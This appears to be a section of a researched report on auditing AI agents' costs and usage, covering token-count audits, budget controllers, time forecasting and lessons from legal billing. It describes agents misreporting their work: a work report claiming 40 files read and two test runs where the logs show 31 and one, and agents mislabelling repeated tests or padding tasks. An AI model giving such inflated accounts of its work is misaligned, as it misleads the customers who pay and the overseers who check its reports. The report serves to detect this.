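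The researchers chose 100 stopped runs, half of which would have succeeded with more budget, so guessing would be right 50% of the time on average. Six controller models scored between 49% and 67%. With only 100 cases, guessing would often score from 40% to 60%, so only Claude Haiku 4.5 (65%) and Claude Opus 4.7 (67%) clearly did better than chance. Ramp says four of the six models approved nearly every request, but its accuracy figures imply that they approved only 53% to 59%. Those four seem to have struggled to tell which runs would succeed with more budget, rather than approving requests too readily.

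When Ramp told the controllers each run's actual chance of success, all six decided correctly every time, so the arithmetic was not the obstacle. The controllers were also easily swayed by recommendations from "a colleague". GPT-5.4 Mini scored 98% when the recommendation was correct and 6% when it was wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 was the least affected, scoring 64% and 52%. An agent that overclaims would in effect be giving the controller bad advice, which is a reason to keep its work report away from whoever approves its budget.

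### When a tally helps

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, had more success with a visible budget. Their agents answered difficult questions by searching the web and reading pages, with separate limits on searches and page reads. After every tool result, a tracker showed how many calls the agent had used and how many remained. The prompt also included instructions on how to search when the budget was plentiful and when it was running low.

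The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online.

| | Limit per tool | Correct answers | Searches per question | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tracker | 10 calls | 10.3% | 7.9 | 5.2 cents |
| No tracker | 100 calls | 12.6% | 14.2 | 9.9 cents |
| Tracker | 10 calls | 12.8% | 8.5 | 6.8 cents |

With the tracker and a limit of 10, the agent did as well as an untracked agent with a limit of 100, at 31.3% lower cost. But it spent more than the untracked agent with the same limit, so the tracker mainly helped it make better use of its allowance rather than spend less.

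Liu and colleagues got larger gains by having the agent use the tally to make decisions. Their full system, BATS, adjusts its plan to the remaining budget. Whenever the agent proposes an answer, BATS checks it and decides whether to investigate further, try another approach or stop. With a limit of 100 calls per tool, it answered 24.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 12.6% for the plain agent. Some of that gain came from making new attempts until the budget ran out. BATS scored 18.7% when it stopped at the first answer that passed the check, and removing both planning and checking cut the score to 14.6%.

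Several differences could explain why this worked and Ramp's meter did not. An agent decides directly whether to make another search, whereas its token count is a by-product of everything it does. Liu and colleagues told the agent how to adapt to the remaining budget, while Ramp mainly warned it what would happen if the budget ran out. The models and tasks also differed, so comparing the two studies cannot show which difference mattered. Ramp cites Liu and colleagues as evidence that budgets help only when something outside the agent connects them to tracking and planning.

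### Judging time

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) is the most thorough test of how well agents forecast and track time. The researchers gave three recent models 222 tasks from 18 existing test collections, ranging from exam questions to research projects. Each model ran in its vendor's own harness at maximum effort. The models forecast how long each task would take, and the researchers timed them on the same tasks in separate runs. Other runs tested whether the agents could work for a requested length of time.

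| Model | Median forecast | Median actual time | Typical forecast error | Runs that ended within 5% of the requested time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 minutes | 13 minutes | 2.6-fold | 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 minutes | 6 minutes | 3.8-fold | 39% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 2.9-fold | 63% |

A 2.6-fold error on a ten-minute task means a forecast of about 26 minutes or 4 minutes. Most forecasts were too high, from 63% of Fable's to 83% of Sol's. The models did adjust for task length, since their forecasts rose roughly in proportion to the actual times. Sol resembled agent A in the earlier example, except that Sol's forecasts were about three times too high.

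Garikaparthi found a larger bias in GPT-5 on 68 short tasks. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.55 with the actual times, but the median forecast was 6.1 times too long. The forecasts seemed to depend on how hard a task sounded. On 11 pairs of tasks in which the harder-sounding one was faster, GPT-5 correctly picked the slower task only twice.

Agents therefore tend to forecast too much time and too few tokens. The time forecasts may reflect how long people take, while the token forecasts leave out many of the tokens used for rereading. A customer who relies on both would find that the run finishes sooner and costs more than expected.

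Agents estimated much more accurately after a run than before it, provided they could see evidence of the time taken. For 23 tasks, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked each agent how long its finished run had taken. Sol was typically off by only 7%. Transcripts contain many clues, such as timestamps in logs and the duration of each tool call, and many agents searched for them. When the researchers removed the clues, Sol's typical error grew to 5.4-fold, and the errors of Fable and Astra rose to about 2.6-fold. Much of this error came from short exam questions. On the other tasks, errors without clues were between 1.4-fold and 2.0-fold.

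The answers were almost exact when a tool reported the elapsed time. In Garikaparthi's experiments, which gave the models no timing information, GPT-4o gave "30 seconds" as the duration of tasks that lasted ten minutes. A harness could prevent most of these errors by giving the model the elapsed time, and it could supply token counts too. Without these figures, a model's later statement about tokens is more likely to be a guess than one about time, because ordinary logs contain timestamps but seldom token counts. A harness may also delete the timestamps when it condenses a long conversation.

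An agent can also work for about as long as requested without using the time productively. The requested times in AgentTime ranged from one minute to 60 hours, and each task's longest request was typically 16 times its shortest. Astra worked about 12 times as long on the longest requests as on the shortest, but its score improved on only 23% of tasks. Among 158 Astra runs with readable, timestamped transcripts, the agent rechecked earlier work near the end in 74 and idled after apparently finishing in 14. On one exam question, Fable was asked to work for 75 seconds, had its answer after about 20, and then kept checking the clock until the time was up.

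These agents were following an instruction to work for the full period, so the extra time is not evidence of padding for profit. Its cost depends on the pricing. Sleeping uses almost no tokens but can add to a charge for running time, while repeated checking adds to both token use and running time. An agent reporting its work honestly would say that it finished early and waited, but Ofengenden and Andriushchenko did not test whether agents disclose this.

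## Can a provider's token count be checked from outside?

A harness can look up how many tokens a run used, but that figure comes from the provider's meter. The customer can check the arithmetic and recount the visible text, but cannot check the token counts for hidden reasoning or cache use.

Since 2025, researchers have designed several audits of providers' token counts. In simulations, an auditor with access to the model can check counts of visible text quickly and reliably. Audits of hidden reasoning are weaker and need evidence from the provider being audited.

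### Why a recount may not match the bill

A model can write the same text with different tokens. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* gives the example of "Damascus", which can be a single token or four ("Da", "ma", "s" and "cus"). A customer can recount the text with the model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, but this gives the standard split, and models sometimes write a different one. A small gap between the recount and the bill is therefore not evidence of cheating. The recount also works only if the provider has published the tokenizer its model actually uses.

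When a provider hides a model's reasoning, the customer may be able to check only a small part of the token count. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun et al., 2025) reproduces the usage record of one request to OpenAI's o4-mini, which lists 2,950 output tokens, including 2,624 reasoning tokens. The customer could count only the other 326, or 11% of the billed output. OpenAI and Google both disclose in their documentation that they charge for hidden reasoning. Some providers show a summary of the reasoning, but its length is a poor guide to the length of the original.

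Recounting tokens would not reveal an error in caching charges, because the customer knows what text the harness sent but not whether the provider still had it cached. The forty-step run priced earlier costs $1.21 if the earlier text is cached at every step and $8.24 if none of it is, but the number of input tokens is 1,960,000 in both cases.

### How much could a provider gain?

Competition can strengthen the incentive to overcharge, as *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* points out. Suppose an honest provider charges $20 per million output tokens, and a dishonest one advertises $16 for the same model. If the dishonest provider reports 12,500 tokens for every 10,000 it generates, both charge 20 cents for the same answer. But the dishonest one looks 20% cheaper and attracts more customers.

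One possible defence is to make providers disclose the probability the model assigned to each possible next token at every step. Many services discard the least likely tokens before choosing one, so customers could use these probabilities to contest a reported split of the text into tokens that the model would never have produced. The paper proves that finding the longest split that would still look plausible is NP-hard, which means no known method can do it efficiently in every case.

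However, a dishonest provider could overcharge without reporting the longest split. In experiments with Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, the researchers found that a provider could overcharge by up to 11.2% and still report only plausible tokens. In that case, the service chose each token from the most likely options that together made up 99% of the probability. The maximum overcharge fell to 1.8% when this threshold was 95% and to 0.28% when it was 90%.

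These experiments used a high randomness setting common in creative writing, so they are weak evidence about coding agents. They also assume that customers see the probabilities, which they usually don't. Without that check, a provider could in theory report up to one token per character, about four times the true count for ordinary English. Anyone with the tokenizer would notice that immediately, but might dismiss a 5% difference.

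None of this shows that a provider has ever misreported its tokens. By doing so, a large company would risk its reputation and breach its own terms of service. The paper argues that companies have taken such risks before when the incentive was strong enough, as when carmakers falsified emissions data. It also notes that many smaller providers with less reputation to lose now sell access to models.

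### Paying by the character

The paper's own remedy is to change how tokens are priced. If every way of splitting a text into tokens costs the same, a provider gains nothing by reporting a different split. Any text can be split into single characters, so each token must cost as much as the characters in it. The paper proves that, among pricing schemes that add up a separate price for each token, only those that meet this condition remove the incentive to misreport the split. The simplest one charges the same price for every character.

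To keep its average margin when charging by the character, a provider would multiply its token price by the average number of tokens per character. At $20 per million tokens and four characters per token, the price would be $5 per million characters. The table compares per-token and per-character prices for replies of 40,000 characters, again assuming that a million tokens cost the provider $12 to produce.

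| Reply | Tokens generated | Tokens reported | Price by token | Price by character | Provider's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, honest count | 10,000 | 10,000 | $0.20 | $0.20 | $0.12 |
| English, inflated count | 10,000 | 12,500 | $0.25 | $0.20 | $0.12 |
| Language with two characters per token | 20,000 | 20,000 | $0.40 | $0.20 | $0.24 |

With payment by the character, inflating the token count no longer earns the provider more, but the provider loses 4 cents on the last reply. In the paper's tests with Llama-3.2-1B and prompts in many languages, a provider that previously had a 40% margin would still have made a profit on 93.3% of replies. The losses came from replies with few characters per token, such as replies to non-English prompts. Speakers of many other languages now pay more than English speakers for similar text, and payment by the character would partly correct this.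 It would also encourage providers to develop tokenizers that fit more text into each token.

If providers charged by the character, they could still raise bills by making their models wordier. Customers also couldn't check the charge for hidden reasoning, because they can't count characters they don't see. In the o4-mini example, per-character pricing would protect the customer on only 11% of the output tokens.

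### Billing errors and disputes

The problems that have come to light involve caching, usage limits and prices. None of them shows that a provider deliberately miscounted tokens.

In early 2026, Claude Code users complained that the agent had become forgetful and that they were reaching their usage limits sooner than expected. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April, traces part of this to a change made on 26 March. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once. The cache would have expired by then, so sending less text would make the session cheaper to resume. Because of a bug, Claude Code kept deleting reasoning at every later turn.

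The model kept working but had less and less of its reasoning for earlier decisions, so it repeated itself and made odd tool choices. Each deletion also changed the start of the next prompt, so it no longer matched the cached version. Anthropic believes the resulting cache misses explain the complaints about usage limits. It fixed the bug on 10 April and reset all subscribers' limits on 23 April. The post does not mention refunds for anyone who had bought extra usage. Anthropic says the bug did not affect its API, which developers use to call its models directly.

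On this account, the meter correctly recorded real extra usage. A perfect token audit would have found nothing wrong, even though customers were getting less work out of their allowance. Customers could hardly have diagnosed the bug themselves, since it had passed both human and automated code reviews. Anthropic itself needed more than a week to find the cause, partly because two unrelated experiments concealed it.

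The same post contains some evidence against a motive to inflate usage. Anthropic had also lowered the default effort setting, mainly to cut delays, and instructed the agent to write less. Both changes would have reduced token use. Anthropic reversed the first after users objected and the second after finding that it made the agent's coding worse. But subscriptions give Anthropic its own reason to save tokens in Claude Code.

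Usage limits have also led to a lawsuit. In *Anthropic hit with lawsuit over its Claude Max usage limits*, Bonifacic (2026) reported in June that the plaintiffs were seeking class-action status. Claude Max is a subscription plan, so the case concerns how much usage a fixed fee buys. A provider could face a dispute over what it had promised even if it counted every token correctly.

Direct evidence of wrong charges comes from resellers. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten gateways, services that sell access to several companies' models through one account. The researchers sent each gateway a standard set of questions for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, then multiplied the gateway's reported token counts by its published prices and compared the result with the actual charge. They also trained a classifier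 to recognise each model from its answers. The table shows OpenAI's own service and four of the gateways, all unnamed in the paper.

| Service | Output tokens reported | Charge above published price | Answers recognised as GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 201,060 | 0% | 98.2% |
| Gateway A | 213,446 | 62.8% | 90.2% |
| Gateway B | 196,651 | 7.6% | 88.0% |
| Gateway C | 365,097 | 0% | 86.2% |
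| Gateway D | 208,578 | 0% | 46.9% |

Gateways A and B charged more than their own figures justified, which a customer could have caught by checking the arithmetic. The other eight charged the right amount for the tokens they reported, but their bills could still be wrong. Gateway C reported 82% more output tokens than OpenAI. It may have returned longer answers, used a different model or miscounted, and comparing its charges with its own token count cannot show which. Gateway D's arithmetic was correct, but the classifier recognised fewer than half of its answers as coming from the model it advertised.

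Caching discounts often disappeared as well. OpenAI charged the lower rate for 67,705 of 139,025 input tokens. Lin and colleagues recorded no cached tokens for seven of the ten gateways, meaning that the service either had no separate cache price or failed to apply the discount. The lost discounts added little to the total cost here because most of it came from the answers, but they would add far more for an agent that rereads its context at every step.

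### A statistical test for visible tokens

A customer who finds a few extra tokens on one bill cannot tell whether the model split the text into tokens in an unusual way or the provider misreported the split. Differences that come from the model should average out over many replies. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) bases a test on this, which requires an auditor who can see the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens.

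1. The auditor sends the provider a randomly chosen prompt and receives the reply with its reported tokens.
2. The auditor uses the model's probabilities to estimate how many tokens the model would use, on average, to write exactly that text.
3. The auditor subtracts this estimate from the reported count. The difference, E, is the evidence from that reply.
4. The auditor updates a running score, M, which starts at 1. Each reply multiplies it by 1 + λE, where λ is a small number that sets how strongly the score reacts.
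5. If M exceeds 20, the auditor flags the provider. Otherwise the auditor sends another prompt.

With λ at 0.07, a reply with three tokens more than expected multiplies the score by 1.21, and one with three fewer multiplies it by 0.79. After one of each, the score is about 0.96 times its starting value.

The score works like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the provider is cheating. If the provider is honest, E is zero on average, so the bets are fair and the gambler's expected wealth stays at $1. As long as λ is small enough to keep the score from turning negative, the chance that an honest provider's score ever reaches 20 and triggers a false alarm is at most 5%, however many replies the auditor checks. A higher chance would push the gambler's expected wealth above $1. To limit false alarms to 1%, the auditor would wait until the score reached 100.

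If the provider adds tokens, the score tends to grow exponentially. The table shows how many replies the test would need if the provider added the same number of tokens to every reply and the auditor's estimate were always exact.

| Extra tokens per reply | Score multiplied by | Replies needed to exceed 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 | 45 |
| 2 | 1.14 | 23 |
| 3 | 1.21 | 16 |

Velasco and colleagues simulated honest and dishonest providers serving three small open models. They audited each honest provider 150 times, using up to 100 replies per audit, and never flagged one. Their test caught the dishonest providers after fewer than about 70 replies, including those that added only about one token per reply. The number of replies needed to detect misreporting varied more when the provider misreported only where the result looked plausible.

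An auditor can also run the test on old bills if customers saved the reported tokens. This could catch earlier misreporting by a provider that becomes honest when it learns of an audit.

The main obstacle is getting access to the model's probabilities. Anyone with enough computing power can obtain them from an open model, but the owner of a closed model would have to grant access. The researchers point to the EU's AI Act, which lets authorities demand the source code of high-risk systems when other checks have failed. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* notes, however, that the Act mainly addresses safety and fundamental rights rather than billing. The researchers have not tried the test on a real provider. The test also needs the text of the reply, so it cannot check hidden reasoning.

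### Committing to hidden reasoning

*CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to audit hidden reasoning without publishing it. The provider has to commit to a record of the reasoning before it knows which parts the auditor will inspect.

The method relies on hashes, short codes calculated from data. Changing the data changes the code, and finding different data with the same code is practically impossible. It also uses embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a piece of text. An audit works as follows:

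1. The provider divides the reasoning into blocks of, for example, 512 tokens. It makes a fingerprint of each token by combining the token's embedding with that of its block.
2. It hashes every fingerprint, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single code remains. It gives this code, called the root, to an independent auditor.
3. If the customer suspects a bill, the auditor selects some blocks, 30% by default, and asks for the fingerprints of about a tenth of the tokens in each. The provider must also supply the other hashes needed to recalculate the root. If the result differs from the original root, the record has changed.
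4. Two small neural networks judge whether the selected tokens fit their block and whether the block is relevant to the answer. This is meant to catch filler.
5. If the evidence passes, the audit ends. If it fails, the auditor inspects more blocks. If no round passes, the auditor flags the provider, and the customer can demand to see the reasoning.

Pairing the hashes keeps the audit small. For 10,000 reasoning tokens, the provider builds a tree with room for 16,384 (2¹⁴) fingerprints. The auditor needs only 14 other hashes to link any one fingerprint to the root. Building the tree takes little computing time compared with running the model.

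The relevance check is CoIn's weak point. On reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, an open model, CoIn detected up to 94.7% of inflated records when false tokens outnumbered real ones by three to one, but 40.1% when false tokens amounted to 10% of the real ones.

Sun and colleagues argue that providers are also less tempted to inflate token counts by small amounts. But the sums can still be large. In one test run they cite, OpenAI's o3 used 111 million tokens and cost $66,772. According to Wang and colleagues, hidden reasoning accounted for more than 60% of that cost, so inflating the hidden token count by 10% would have added at least $4,000.

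Genuine reasoning can also fail the check, because detours can look like filler. The network that compares blocks with answers accepted only 87.9% of genuine blocks. A large language model that reviewed these rejected blocks also judged 36.7% of them irrelevant. CoIn allows for this by inspecting further blocks before it flags a provider, but that exposes more of the reasoning.

CoIn cannot work without the provider's cooperation, and providers may object even to partial exposure. With blocks of 512 tokens, an honest provider revealed the embeddings of 43% of its blocks on average. Attempts to reconstruct the text from such leaks recovered much of the meaning but little of the wording. A company that hides its model's reasoning to stop competitors from copying the model might consider that too much to reveal.

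### Predicting the length of hidden reasoning

Wang and colleagues' system, PALACE, estimates how much reasoning an answer should have needed. An auditor trains a small language model on examples containing a prompt, the full reasoning and the answer. To check a bill, the customer gives PALACE a prompt and its answer. PALACE identifies the subject area, predicts the number of reasoning tokens and compares the prediction with the provider's figure. The customer doesn't need to send the provider any extra requests.

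The researchers tested PALACE on DeepSeek models, whose reasoning is public. They counted a prediction as correct if it was within 33% of the true figure. The results are for a version with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Subject | Predictions within 33% | Average error per request | Error in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 88.4% | 18% | 5% |
| Mathematics | 63.8% | 36% | 7% |
| Medicine | 59.7% | 34% | 17% |
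| Coding | 58.4% | 48% | 8% |

With a tolerance of 33%, PALACE would wrongly flag 42% of honest coding bills. Its estimates of totals are more accurate because many of the errors cancel out. But an 8% error in the total would still make it hard to detect a provider that inflated every coding bill by 10%.

A token count prediction applies only to the model and settings that produced its training examples. Token use tends to rise with the effort setting, so an unexpectedly large count could mean overcharging, a change of settings, or a model that reasoned for longer than usual.

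PALACE also needs training examples from the provider. Wang and colleagues assume that an auditor can verify that the provider's own model produced them, but a dishonest provider would have a reason to choose or alter the examples. *Token Inflation* (2026) finds that dishonest providers can pass audits with inflated counts when the audits rely on evidence the providers supply, and calls for independently verifiable evidence of the computation itself.

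A vendor that runs an agent on its own servers may charge for model calls and tool calls that the customer never sees. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) uses the term "call inflation" for overstating these calls and argues that auditors should look for it as well as for inflated token counts. CoIn and PALACE examine the reasoning behind an answer and do not check how many calls an agent made.

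### Testing a service with ordinary requests

An auditor can work without evidence from the provider by sending ordinary requests and examining the replies. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* uses this approach to look for services that secretly make a model write more. It assumes the token count is correct, so it tests for padded replies rather than inflated counts.

The auditor sends each of 20 questions twice, once unchanged and once with an instruction that should lengthen the answer. Normally the second answer is much longer. If the provider has already pushed the model to write at length, the extra instruction makes less difference. The auditor then calculates a score from the three most suspicious pairs of answers.

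In tests on four open models, the audit's detection score averaged 85.1% across services that lengthened anywhere from none to all of their answers. It wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of normal services on average, but the rate reached 7.3% for one model whose standing instructions told it only to be a helpful assistant.

The researchers then audited 15 third-party services that advertised OpenAI models and flagged seven. They stress that this does not prove any service lengthened answers on purpose. The results may partly reflect the models, since all four services offering GPT-4o mini passed, while seven of the ten offering GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.6 models failed. The researchers had set the test's thresholds using open models, and none of the 15 services was OpenAI's own, so they had no baseline for the newer models.

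Some of the variation was between services advertising the same model. One service offering GPT-5.6-luna failed and another passed. Of the three offering GPT-5.4, one passed. These differences could come from hidden instructions, substituted models or chance. A customer could reasonably use such a result to choose between sellers, but would need more evidence to accuse one of fraud.

### Evidence the provider does not control

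Stronger audits would link the bill to the computation. The three main ways to do this are special hardware, mathematical proof, and running the model again. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* suggests the first two as possible solutions but leaves them to future research.

**Attested hardware** runs a program in a protected part of a chip, called a trusted execution environment. The chip signs a statement identifying the program and its result with a key that the manufacturer can certify. If the model and the token counter both ran there, the customer could check the signature on each count without seeing the reasoning.

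The customer would still have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Someone independent would also have to inspect the approved program, because the signature shows which program ran, not whether it counts correctly. The protection has to work even against the provider, which has physical possession of the chip. Providers would also have to adopt the system and build the infrastructure for it, and none of these audit studies measures what that would cost.

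**Cryptographic proof of inference** would let a customer check the token count without trusting a chip. The provider would publish a commitment to its model, similar to the root in CoIn, and attach to each answer a mathematical proof that the committed model produced it in the stated number of tokens. With a zero-knowledge proof, the customer could verify this without learning the model's parameters or its hidden reasoning.

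The main drawback is that generating such a proof generally takes far more computation than generating the answer, because the provider has to prove the arithmetic behind every token. An agent run with forty model calls would need proof for all of them. Proving a random sample of answers would take less computation, but the check would work only if the provider had to commit to every count before learning which answers the auditor would choose.

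In **re-execution**, a third-party auditor runs the same model on the same input. The auditor can feed the original text to the model and check how likely each token was. Generating the text again would not normally reproduce the original, because models choose tokens partly at random and small numerical differences between chips can change a choice. Checking the text also takes less computing time than generating it, because the model can process all of it at once.

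In the forty-step example, each step only adds to the context, so an auditor could check the whole run by having the model read about 88,500 tokens once. At Anthropic's input rate for Opus 5.5, that would cost roughly 35 cents, compared with $1.21 for the run itself. Auditing one run in a hundred would therefore add about 0.3% to the total cost, not counting the auditor's time.

Anyone with suitable hardware and the full text can already run this check on open models. For Claude or GPT models, the provider would have to give the auditor access to the model and to the hidden reasoning. Even then, the auditor would need to know that the text came from the billed run, which its plausibility alone would not prove. A commitment made at the time of the run would prevent later changes to the text, but only attested hardware or a cryptographic proof could show that the model generated it in that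 run.

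## What can be taken from audits of lawyers', contractors' and doctors' bills?

Few customers have attested hardware or an auditor with access to the model, so most must judge an agent's bill from ordinary records. Lawyers' clients are in a similar position, because lawyers do most of their work out of their clients' sight. According to the State Bar of California's *Analysis of Potential Bill Padding and Other Billing Issues* (2016), a guide for arbitrators in fee disputes, it is almost impossible to be certain that any single entry on a lawyer's bill is false. Arbitrators instead look at how the lawyer made the records, who did the work, and whether the hours fit the result.

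Auditors of US defence contractors also make surprise visits, and auditors of medical claims use the errors in a random sample to estimate the errors in the whole bill. Auditors can adapt all of these methods to agents. Some work better on agents than on people, because a harness can log every step as it happens.

### Which work a seller may charge for

American rules on hourly billing rest largely on the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 93-379, issued in 1993. The opinion allows lawyers who bill by the hour to charge only for time they actually spent. The D.C. Bar relied on it in the case of a lawyer who had added an undisclosed premium to an hourly bill and labelled the total "services". This resembles the practice of the gateways that charged more than their published token prices.

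The opinion also covers shared and reused work. The North Carolina State Bar applies it to a lawyer who charges $200 an hour and spends one hour in court for four clients. The lawyer may not bill each client for the full hour, which would total $800, but may bill each for a quarter of an hour, or $50, if the clients agree. A lawyer who reuses an old document may not charge a second client for the hours it originally took to write.

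Cached tokens are one equivalent of reused work. Anthropic charges much less for reading them than for new input, so the customer gets much of the saving. An agent vendor could more easily keep the saving for itself. Suppose its agent spends $6 on researching a tax rule for one customer and then gives the stored answer to three others. Under the lawyers' rule, the other three would pay only for finding and adapting the answer. If the vendor charged them $6 each, none of them could detect the overcharge from their own records, because each bill would look reasonable. An auditor would have to compare all four bills with the tokens the vendor actually used.

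In an earlier opinion, the North Carolina State Bar distinguishes "time padding" (billing for time the lawyer did not spend) from "task padding" (billing for unnecessary tasks). The first corresponds to overcharging by an agent's seller, and the second to padding. The Bar considers both dishonest because a lawyer has a duty to act in the client's best interests. A price per token does not by itself create such a duty, so a customer who wants protection against padding has to get it into the contract.

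That opinion was about billing clients for office email. A lawyer charged for writing to a paralegal, the paralegal charged for reading the message and replying, and the lawyer charged again for reading the reply. Over several months, this could add hundreds of dollars to a client's bill. The Bar allows such charges if the messages help the case and the total is not clearly excessive.

Agents and subagents exchange messages in the same way, and the customer pays for both writing and reading them. At Opus 5.5 rates, a 1,000-token message costs only 2 cents to write and 0.4 cents to read once without caching. Subagents add more to the bill when they reopen files that the main agent has already read. The State Bar of California warns arbitrators about similar charges from junior lawyers who join a case for a month or two and bill for reviewing the file.

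Lawyers disagree about who should benefit when AI saves time. The American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 512* (2024) says that a lawyer who spends 15 minutes instructing an AI tool may bill for those 15 minutes and for the time spent checking the draft. It adds that charging the same flat fee as before may be unreasonable if the tool makes the work much faster. The Supreme Court of Virginia's *Legal Ethics Opinion 1901* (2025) denies that flat fees must fall in proportion to the time saved, because using AI well also takes skill. Both say that hourly bills must reflect the time actually spent. A vendor that charges by the token is in the same position as a lawyer who bills by the hour, so if a better harness halves the tokens used, the customer's bill should fall accordingly.

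### Records made during the work

Lawyers are supposed to record their time as they work, but many do it days or months later. The State Bar of California is especially wary of lawyers who go through an old file and assign a time to every letter and email. The resulting bill looks precise but may be largely guesswork. The Defense Contract Audit Agency, which audits US defence contractors, expects contractors' employees to record their own hours every day and assign them to the right project. If they correct an entry, the original should remain visible.

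An agent's transcript is a better record than either, because the harness logs each tool call when it happens. The agent's work report resembles the lawyer's reconstructed bill, since the agent writes it at the end, sometimes from a condensed version of the conversation. Arbitrators treat entries such as 8.0 or 9.0 hours as probable estimates, and a customer could treat "about 40 files" in a work report the same way.

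Outside records can expose false entries. In one of the State Bar's examples, a lawyer bills four hours for a deposition, but the official transcript shows it lasted from 10 to 11 a.m. In another, the lawyer bills for a meeting in Los Angeles on a day when the client was abroad. For a coding agent, comparable evidence includes the project's version history and the logs of a separate test server. An unexplained false entry may also justify distrusting the others, so one invented test run would be a good reason to check the rest of an agent's report.

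**Task codes** let clients add up the time spent on each kind of work. The American Bar Association's codes divide litigation into five groups, from case assessment to appeal. As Thomson Reuters' *Task and Activity Codes* explains, a lawyer researching a motion for summary judgment might enter L240 for the task (dispositive motions) and A102 for the activity (research). Many clients require task codes for at least some work, but few require activity codes. Some kinds of work have more detailed codes, such as the LEDES Oversight Committee's *LOC eDiscovery Codes*, which divide the searching of electronic documents into 9 phases and 25 tasks.

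With these totals, an arbitrator can compare the hours with the result. If a lawyer billed 25 hours for a four-page document of standard text, the arbitrator may ask the lawyer to justify the time. But a total for L240 covers every motion of that kind, so it does not show how long any one took.

A harness could tag each agent step with its task and with an activity such as reading, editing or testing. A customer could then see that a one-line repair used 1.5 million tokens, 600,000 of them on repeated tests. The harness can identify the activity from the tool call, but usually not the purpose. If the agent supplies the purpose, the tag is another claim to check, because the agent could label its tenth identical test run "final validation".

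**Block billing** means putting several tasks under a single charge. The State Bar gives the example of a 3.6-hour entry for reading an email, retrieving a file, making a call and sending a reply. The client could not tell from this entry whether three of those hours went on driving to a storage facility, which is a job for a secretary. In 2003, the State Bar's fee arbitration committee wrote that block billing may increase recorded time by 10% to 30%. The 2016 guide repeats this range without supporting data and says arbitrators need not stay within it.

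An auditor can misuse such a figure, as a trial judge did in *Welch v. Metropolitan Life Insurance Company*. The judge cut all of a law firm's hours by 20% for block billing, citing the middle of the committee's range. Fisher (2007), writing for a federal appeals court, held that this was too much because barely more than half of the hours were block billed, so the cut was in effect a 40% penalty on those hours. The court upheld a separate 20% cut for billing in quarter-hour units, because the trial judge had linked it to short calls and emails that the firm had billed as 15 minutes each.

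Cloud bills that list all of a company's Claude usage on one line are an extreme form of block billing. A customer who cannot get a breakdown has reason to dispute the charge, but any reduction should apply only to the part that nobody can explain.

Large minimum units inflate bills too. The State Bar describes a lawyer who charges $300 an hour in quarter-hour units and does four separate tasks of under three minutes each. The client pays $300 for less than 12 minutes of work, an effective rate of over $1,500 an hour. OpenAI's 20-minute sessions for running code can have a similar effect. If four agents each start a separate container and use it for three minutes, the customer pays for 80 minutes of container time but uses only 12.

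### Reconciling the three records

Suppose a customer asks an agent to review and repair a program. The agent reports that it read 40 files and ran the tests twice. The bill lists 1.9 million input tokens. To check both, an auditor could proceed as follows:

1. List every model request on the bill and match it to a step in the transcript.
2. Add up the input tokens of the matched requests. In this example, the main transcript accounts for 1.4 million, leaving 0.5 million unexplained.
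3. Look for other agents, retries and duplicate entries. The main transcript shows that the agent started two subagents, and their logs account for the remaining 0.5 million tokens.
4. Count the files and test runs in all three logs and compare them with the work report.

| | Work report | Main transcript | Subagents' logs | Usage record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files read | 40 | 31 | No additional files | Not recorded |
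| Test runs | 2 | 1 | 0 | Not recorded |
| Input tokens | Not stated | 1.4 million | 0.5 million | 1.9 million |

The token counts agree, but the work report is wrong about nine files and one test run. An auditor who checked only the bill would have missed the false report. Stopping after the second step would have led the auditor to accuse the provider of billing for 36% more input than the agent used. The subagents' logs matter for both checks, because a subagent could have read the nine missing files.

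A 20% cut to the whole bill would have repeated the mistake from the *Welch* case. It would have removed 380,000 tokens, or 76% of the amount in question, before anyone had looked for an explanation.

Matching totals do not prove that the provider's meter is accurate. Harnesses usually copy their token counts from the usage data that the provider returns with each response, so both totals can contain the same error. For an independent check, the auditor would have to recount the text in the transcript, which brings back the problems of hidden reasoning and cache use. The comparison also doesn't show whether the subagents were worth starting.

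Checking the agent's claims is easier to automate. A script can count file reads and test commands, and a checker such as FaithDetector can compare less precise statements with the transcript. The auditor still has to define "read". If the agent searched all 40 files for a keyword but opened only 31, its claim to have read all 40 might be true in a narrow sense and still mislead the customer.

### What the logs leave out

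A reconciliation needs records that share identifiers and units. Stripe's *AI companies and usage-based billing*, a guide from a company that sells billing software, recommends that each usage event include:

- permanent identifiers for the customer and project
- the time of the action, rather than the time when the system reported it
- the unit and quantity, such as 2,000 input tokens
- an identifier that links the event to a request, session or agent run
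- whether the action is billable, and why
- the version of the record format, so that old and new events remain readable after a price change

Stripe also recommends giving each event a unique number. Billing systems often resend an event when they cannot confirm that it arrived. This avoids losing usage but creates duplicates, and without unique numbers the system may charge twice for the same request. Prices also need dates, because applying this month's rates to last month's usage gives the wrong bill.

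OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, has conventions for language models and agents. The version published in 2025 had separate fields for the model the customer requested and the model that answered, and for input tokens, output tokens and tool calls. Recording the text of the messages was optional. Leaving it out protects confidential material, but the log can then support only a few of the checks described here.

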